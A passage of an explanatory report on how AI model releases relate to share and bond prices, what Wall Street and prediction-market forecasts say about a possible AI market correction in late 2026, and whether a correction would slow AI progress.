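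The strongly linked companies gained 1.7 percentage points more than the weakly linked ones between the day of a release by one of the five leading developers and five trading days later. After adjusting for other known influences on share returns, the difference was 0.9 points and significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence that it wasn't due to chance. Releases from other developers had smaller effects. The strongly linked companies also gained 0.34 points more per week in weeks without a leading developer's release, so only about 1.3 of the 1.7 points exceeded their usual lead.

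This suggests that releases affect share prices, but by a small amount compared with the swings of November 2026. The study doesn't show that releases lift AI shares in general, because it measures only the difference between two groups, and the strongly linked group isn't a list of AI companies. The S&P 500 company with the strongest link is AppLovin, which makes advertising software for mobile apps, while the chip maker AMD is among those with the most negative links.

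Borri and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which found a larger effect after ChatGPT's launch. Companies whose work was highly exposed to the technology gained about 5% relative to the least exposed. ChatGPT surprised far more people than a typical release does, which probably explains much of the difference.

Bond prices offer another test, because investors' expectations about economic growth affect interest rates. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined bond yields in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of models with downloadable weights. Together, the effects roughly cancelled out.

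The reaction of bond yields didn't depend noticeably on the model's Arena score or on how close the model was to the best of its time, which is some evidence against using yields to gauge capability. But the 47 periods of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number of trading days between late 2022 and August 2025, so many of the periods overlap. Björkegren's method allows for this, but it is still hard to separate the effect of one release from that of the next. His results for shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

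### Why share prices are a poor gauge of capability

A share entitles its owner to part of one company's future profits. If investors expect those profits to grow steadily, a simple formula gives the share's value:

P = D/(r − g)

D is the company's payout per share next year, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and g is the yearly growth they expect. With D = $4, r = 9% and g = 5%, the share is worth $100. It is worth $80 if interest rates rise and investors demand 10%, or if they still demand 9% but expect growth of only 4%. An outsider who sees the price fall by 20% can't tell which happened, and in the first case nothing about the company or its technology has changed.

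Even expected profit growth is only loosely connected to capability. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and one developer receives half of that at a 30% profit margin, earning $15 billion. Better models then double total spending to $200 billion. But rivals have improved too, so the developer's share falls to 40%, and price cuts reduce its margin to 15%. It now earns $12 billion, 20% less than before, although AI has become much more useful.

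Share prices also reflect the progress that investors expect. If investors expect a developer's models to improve greatly every few months, another great improvement gives them no reason to pay more for its shares. Slower progress would lower the price, even if the new model were the best in the world. The size of a price change after a release therefore reflects, at most, how far the model differed from expectations, which nobody can observe directly.

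AI also has no single share price. James Reilly of Capital Economics told investors that parts of the industry "no longer move as one", pointing to Anthropic's successful offering while other AI shares fell. A cheaper model can help companies that use AI, hurt developers that sell competing models, and either help or hurt chip makers, depending on how much more people use AI. OpenAI isn't listed, so investors who want to bet on it have to buy shares in companies like SoftBank or Microsoft, which own stakes in it but have many other businesses.

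Share prices can still affect future capability. Developers and data-centre companies pay for chips partly with money from investors and lenders, so a long fall in share prices could leave them with less computing power for training and research. New models would take time to show the effect, and a company with enough cash or existing chips could keep improving its models while its share price fell.

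## Forecasts of an AI market correction

On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October peak, and forecasters disagreed about whether it would fall further. Each forecast depends on an assumption about AI capability that forecasters seldom state. Prices could fall because AI progress stalls. They could also fall while progress continues, if competition keeps profits small or profits come too late for companies that have borrowed heavily. Most Wall Street strategists expect earnings to justify current prices or higher ones.

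### If progress stalls

Very few published forecasts of a correction depend on AI progress stalling. Marcus's comes closest, but even he allowed in November that the models may be improving. Strategists tend to treat disappointing AI as one risk among many. *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) lists it alongside Nvidia's troubles, interest rates and geopolitical tensions, without giving a probability.

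In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend the view that AI will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. This view depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, so it could be right even if models keep improving rapidly. They warn that people drawn to it by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it.

### If profits are too small or too late

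The research firm Capital Economics made several forecasts of an AI market correction in 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *One AI bubble has already burst* that the firm's economist John Higgins saw no bubble left in valuations by March, because technology shares had become cheaper relative to earnings. Higgins thought the remaining bubble might be in the earnings themselves.

Accounting rules make that possible. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $100 billion that cost Nvidia $30 billion to make. Nvidia books a $70 billion profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its cost over five years, at $20 billion a year. Together they report $50 billion of extra profit in the first year, before any customer has paid for AI. In each of the next four years, their combined profit is $20 billion lower unless revenue from AI customers makes up the difference.

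In June, Capital Economics forecast that the S&P 500 would rise to 8,250 by the end of 2026 and fall to 6,500 a year later (Ma, 2026, *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*). By September, the firm's "best guess" was that the AI bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* The index had already fallen more than 10% by 20 November 2026, so the decline came earlier and from a lower peak than the firm expected.

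Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports on Capital Economics' November forecast. The firm's Vicky Redwood expects AI to spread and raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years. But she calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify planned investment. She therefore expects investment to fall by about 10% in 2028, and the S&P 500 to end 2027 at about 6,490, which is 17% below its October peak and almost the same level as in the June forecast.

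In October, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard predicted a harder fall. According to 董's *AI崩盘终极推演*, he expects the boom to end in early 2028, with the S&P 500 falling 30% and technology shares 40%. He estimates that AI needs $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, about 14 times the current level. Reaching that level in four years would require growth of 93% a year, compared with 78% for Redwood's tenfold increase. Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster than both rates, but OpenAI's was flat this autumn.

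Perkins also says that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1% of their customers, mostly unprofitable start-ups that depend on venture capital. If investors stopped funding these start-ups, they would have to cut their spending on AI, however good the models were. The concentration itself is less of a concern, since 1% of a million customers would be 10,000.

In mid-September, Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,300 by the end of 2027. By early October he had cut his forecast to 5,000, as 卞 (2026) reports in *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*. He cited inflation and rising borrowing costs, at a time when the largest cloud companies had used up most of their free cash flow. He conceded that he might be too early and advised clients to wait for a signal before selling.

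The economist Dean Baker (2026) thinks the AI bubble is already deflating. In *The AI Bubble*, he blames questionable financing deals and Nvidia's sales to Chinese front companies, and says Oracle has no other business profitable enough to support its data centres. He allowed that AI shares could partly recover, and they began to do so the day he published.

An earlier bet shows how much depends on the definition of a crash. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not the AI critic) on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of 16.67%. A crash requires two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter with less than $8.5 billion of data-centre revenue at Nvidia. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 42 times its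 annual threshold. Remmelt will almost certainly lose, even though AI shares have sold off severely.

### If earnings justify prices

Most strategists kept their optimistic forecasts through the sell-off. In a November Reuters poll of 42 strategists, analysts and investment managers, the median forecast for the S&P 500 at the end of 2027 was 8,150, according to 中财网's *策略师预测AI驱动下标普500到2027年涨12.6%* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) reports that major brokerages expect a gain of about 17%.

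Some forecasts now imply larger gains only because prices fell after strategists made them. Ma (2026), in *Stock market correction?*, notes that Morgan Stanley's target of 8,700 implied a 15% gain when the bank published it and 26% by the end of that week. The highest target, 10,000, comes from Steve Chiavarone of the fund manager Federated Hermes. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, describes the fall as another correction in a bull market. In September he had cut his target for the end of 2026 from 8,400 to 7,900, expecting a chance to buy after the midterm elections.

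A target is a forecast of earnings per share multiplied by the price investors will pay for each dollar of earnings, called the multiple. In Ro's collection, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley both use earnings of $420, but Bank of America's target of 7,800 implies a multiple of 18.6, while Morgan Stanley's implies 20.7. The banks therefore disagree about how confident investors will be.

Redwood's forecast is harder to reconcile with those earnings. At JPMorgan's multiple of 19, an index of 6,490 corresponds to earnings of about $342. Strategists expect earnings to grow by about 16% in 2027, so $420 next year implies about $362 this year. For the index to be at 6,490, earnings would have to fall by about 6% from this year's level, or investors would have to pay a much lower multiple.

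Strategists write about earnings, interest rates and AI spending, and say little about what the models will be able to do. Morgan Stanley's reasons for its forecast include continued AI investment and adoption, and Citi expects the build-out to continue at a slower pace. Better models may help, but these forecasts could be right even if models improve only modestly, provided customers keep finding uses for existing ones.

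The table compares the main forecasts with the S&P 500's close of 7,297 on 4 December.

| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Forecast for the S&P 500 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | June | 8,250 at end of 2026 | +13% |
| JPMorgan | June | 7,800 at end of 2026 | +7% |
| Yardeni | September | 7,900 at end of 2026 | +8% |
| Panmure Liberum | October | 5,000 at end of 2027 | −31% |
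| TS Lombard | October | 30% fall in early 2028 | no level given |
| Capital Economics | November | about 6,490 at end of 2027 | −11% |
| Bank of America | November | 7,800 at end of 2027 | +7% |
| Reuters poll, median | November | 8,150 at end of 2027 | +12% |
| Morgan Stanley | November | 8,700 at end of 2027 | +19% |
| Federated Hermes | November | 10,000 at end of 2027 | +37% |

### Prediction markets and surveys

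The prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of 2026. The price implied a 12% chance in August, according to Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* By 10 October, four days after the market's peak, it implied 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Much of that drop may reflect the shorter time left. If the daily risk had stayed the same, a 12% chance in mid-August would have fallen to about 7% by 10 October.

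These odds measure the chance of something more severe than an ordinary correction. Under the rules given in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, at least three listed events must happen within 90 days. The events include a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares, a 40% fall in a fund of chip makers' shares, and the bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic. On 20 November Nvidia was 47.5% below its peak, just short of the threshold, so people who bet against a burst may win even after a fall that severe.

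Kalshi, another prediction market, took bets on whether the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 in 2026. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that the implied chance fell from 72% on 13 October to 6% on 20 November. The October price looks poor in hindsight, although events with a 72% chance fail to happen 28% of the time.

Polymarket traders had correctly predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares in nearly 79% of hundreds of markets, but they missed the fall in October (Thoelcke, 2026, *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*). Someone who always bets on a rise can build a good record during a long boom and still miss its end.

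Professional investors had worried about a bubble for longer. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) cites a Bank of America poll from December 2025 in which investors named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. The poll doesn't give the probability investors assigned to a bubble.

Some investors fear that AI's success will lower the value of existing companies. Software companies' shares fell by about a third from their peak in early 2026 because investors expected AI agents to replace their products. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* describes a survey that asked finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the stock market value of companies with many white-collar employees. Even assuming such a boom, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and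 10% agreed, weighted by confidence.

### From a weak launch to a correction

People sometimes treat a disappointing model as a sign that progress has stalled, and therefore that share prices will fall. An example with invented numbers shows how little the first observation need change the final forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that capability has reached a plateau. A muted launch is 80% likely if it has and 50% likely if it hasn't. After a muted launch, the probability of a plateau is

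(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16/0.56 ≈ 29%

Suppose also that a correction is 70% likely with a plateau and 30% likely without one. The probability of a correction is then 38% before the launch (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) and 41% after it. Even if every plateau led to a muted launch, the probability would rise only to 43%.

A muted launch is weak evidence of a plateau because muted launches are also common when there is no plateau. GPT-5 had one while progress was close to its earlier trend, and reviewers disliked GPT-6.2 Astra although most of its scores rose. Someone who thought launches were almost always well received during rapid progress would have reason to treat a muted launch as stronger evidence.

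But the example leaves out a more direct way that a weak launch could cause a correction. Customers who dislike a model may buy less of it, so the developer earns less even if capability keeps rising. Suppose that without a plateau, a correction is 40% likely after a muted launch and 20% likely after a successful one. The average probability without a plateau is still 30%, because the two kinds of launch are then equally likely. The overall probability of a correction after a muted launch is now 49%.

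| | Before the launch | After, through capability only | After, through revenue too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a plateau | 20% | 29% | 29% |
| Chance of a correction | 38% | 41% | 49% |

Most of the 11-point rise comes from revenue, so an investor can reasonably worry about a bad launch without concluding much about AI progress. Ignoring the effect of revenue also makes a correction look like stronger evidence of a plateau. After both a muted launch and a correction, the chance of a plateau would be 48% if revenue were ignored, but 41% if it were included.

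There have been too few launches to settle these estimates. The S&P 500 ended 2025 up 16% despite GPT-5's reception that August. AI shares fell on 4 December 2026 after news of OpenAI's weak revenue, which better fits a correction triggered by weak revenue than one triggered by product reception, though Nvidia's accounting problems were also in the news that day.

### Evidence on profits

Rogelberg cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of companies use AI regularly, but Todd estimates that AI helped with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. AI use therefore has plenty of room to grow, and a company can count as an adopter without having changed much.

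Evidence that AI raises productivity is much thinner for whole companies than for individual tasks. The ten returning developers in METR's trial took 18% less time with AI. If developers' time is a tenth of a company's costs, the same saving would cut total costs by 1.8%. Ro expects investors to press companies that use AI to show tangible productivity gains in 2027, which suggests that few have done so convincingly.

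Higher productivity also isn't the same as revenue for AI companies. US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, and four years of Redwood's 1% annual gains would raise that to about $31.2 trillion. The $1.2 trillion increase is less than half of the worldwide AI revenue that Perkins thinks the industry needs, and customers will want to keep part of it. AI companies could also earn money by replacing existing businesses and workers, which doesn't require total output to grow as much. Redwood thinks revenue could grow tenfold this way, but only if AI disrupts the economy much faster and more severely than anyone has seen so far.

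When AI prices fall, use has to grow faster than revenue. If prices kept falling at the rate of Zhu's index, very roughly 52% a year, use would have to grow about 185-fold over four years for revenue to grow tenfold. Lower prices don't necessarily hurt profits, because the cost of running a given model falls too. But a developer with long contracts for computing power can't reduce those payments as quickly as its rivals cut prices.

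Models with downloadable weights, called open-weight models, add to the pressure on developers' profits. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to them, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion creating a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until an equally good open-weight model appears. If that takes six months, the developer earns $3 billion and makes a profit. If it takes three months, the developer earns $1.5 billion and loses money, although its model is just as capable.

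The gap between open-weight models and the best US models depends on the task. China's Kimi K3 came close to the best US models overall, but scored less than half of what Claude Opus 5.5 did on FrontierCode 2.0. Perkins says that Chinese open-weight models are rapidly taking market share. Anthropic's growth shows that many customers will still pay for a better model, but it doesn't show that the company's lead will last long enough for it to cover its spending.

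Chip rental prices show demand earlier than company profits do. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* reports that Goldman Sachs uses chip rental and memory prices as leading indicators of a downturn. These prices were near the top of their range since 2022. On 17 August, renting an Nvidia H200 chip cost $4.99 an hour. The indicators track current demand, so they gave little warning of the fall in share prices less than two months later.

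### How well earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including those from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also scored *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
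| Best score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | around $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Forecast errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Company leaders' predictions were more accurate but slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

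Forecasts for a single year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and models reached 40.7%. They expected 60% on the computer-use test OSWorld, where models reached 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. Forecasters therefore didn't always underestimate progress by much, and the longer forecasts went wrong partly because forecasters didn't expect the faster trend to last.

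The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how probable each prediction seemed when it was made, because a correct prediction deserves more credit if most people thought it unlikely.

Revenue, which matters most for share prices, is the main exception to the pattern of underestimates. Superforecasters expected too little from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in annualized revenue for leading developers at the end of 2026 now looks too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone could have predicted the models' progress accurately and still been wrong about revenue.

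Forecasts of share prices deserve less trust. Ro writes that few people have ever predicted one-year market moves consistently, and calls trying to do so close to pointless. Klement cut a target from 8,300 to 5,000 within weeks, which shows how sensitive such targets are to a forecaster's view of borrowing costs. Better forecasts of AI capability wouldn't have made price forecasts reliable, since the S&P 500 fell more than 10% during an autumn when AI progress exceeded almost everyone's expectations.

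### Would a correction slow AI progress?

A severe correction could slow progress by cutting off money for chips. Perkins expects the largest technology companies to survive a crash but predicts defaults among newer cloud companies and independent model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers, so a funding crisis could hit two of the leading AI companies. OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing until 2027 and may have to raise money in a worse market. Anthropic has the proceeds of its offering but has promised to spend nearly ten times that amount.

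A milder correction would probably do less damage, because companies would still add chips while investing less. Ma puts the largest cloud companies' investment at $800 billion in 2026, twice the previous year's, and reports estimates of at least $1 trillion for 2027. If investment then fell 10% from $1 trillion, these companies would still spend $900 billion in 2028. That would raise their total spending since the start of 2025 from $2.2 trillion to $3.1 trillion, an increase of 41%.

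Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If it grew by only 41% a year, a rough estimate from their formula is that capability would rise by about 0.35 units a year instead of 0.55, roughly a third more slowly.

The real slowdown could be smaller, because chips provide more computing power per dollar over time and companies could devote a larger share of them to training. It could also be larger, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. AI companies increasingly use AI agents in their own research, which might make up some of the loss, but those agents need computing power too.

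Chiavarone argues that a modest pullback could help by giving cash flows time to catch up, making the boom easier to sustain. After the dot-com crash, the internet exceeded many optimistic projections, although many of the boom's favourite companies disappeared. The comparison is limited because AI chips become outdated within years, whereas fibre-optic cables from the dot-com boom remained useful for decades. A developer could rely on its existing chips for a while, but a long funding shortage would eventually leave it training new models on old hardware.
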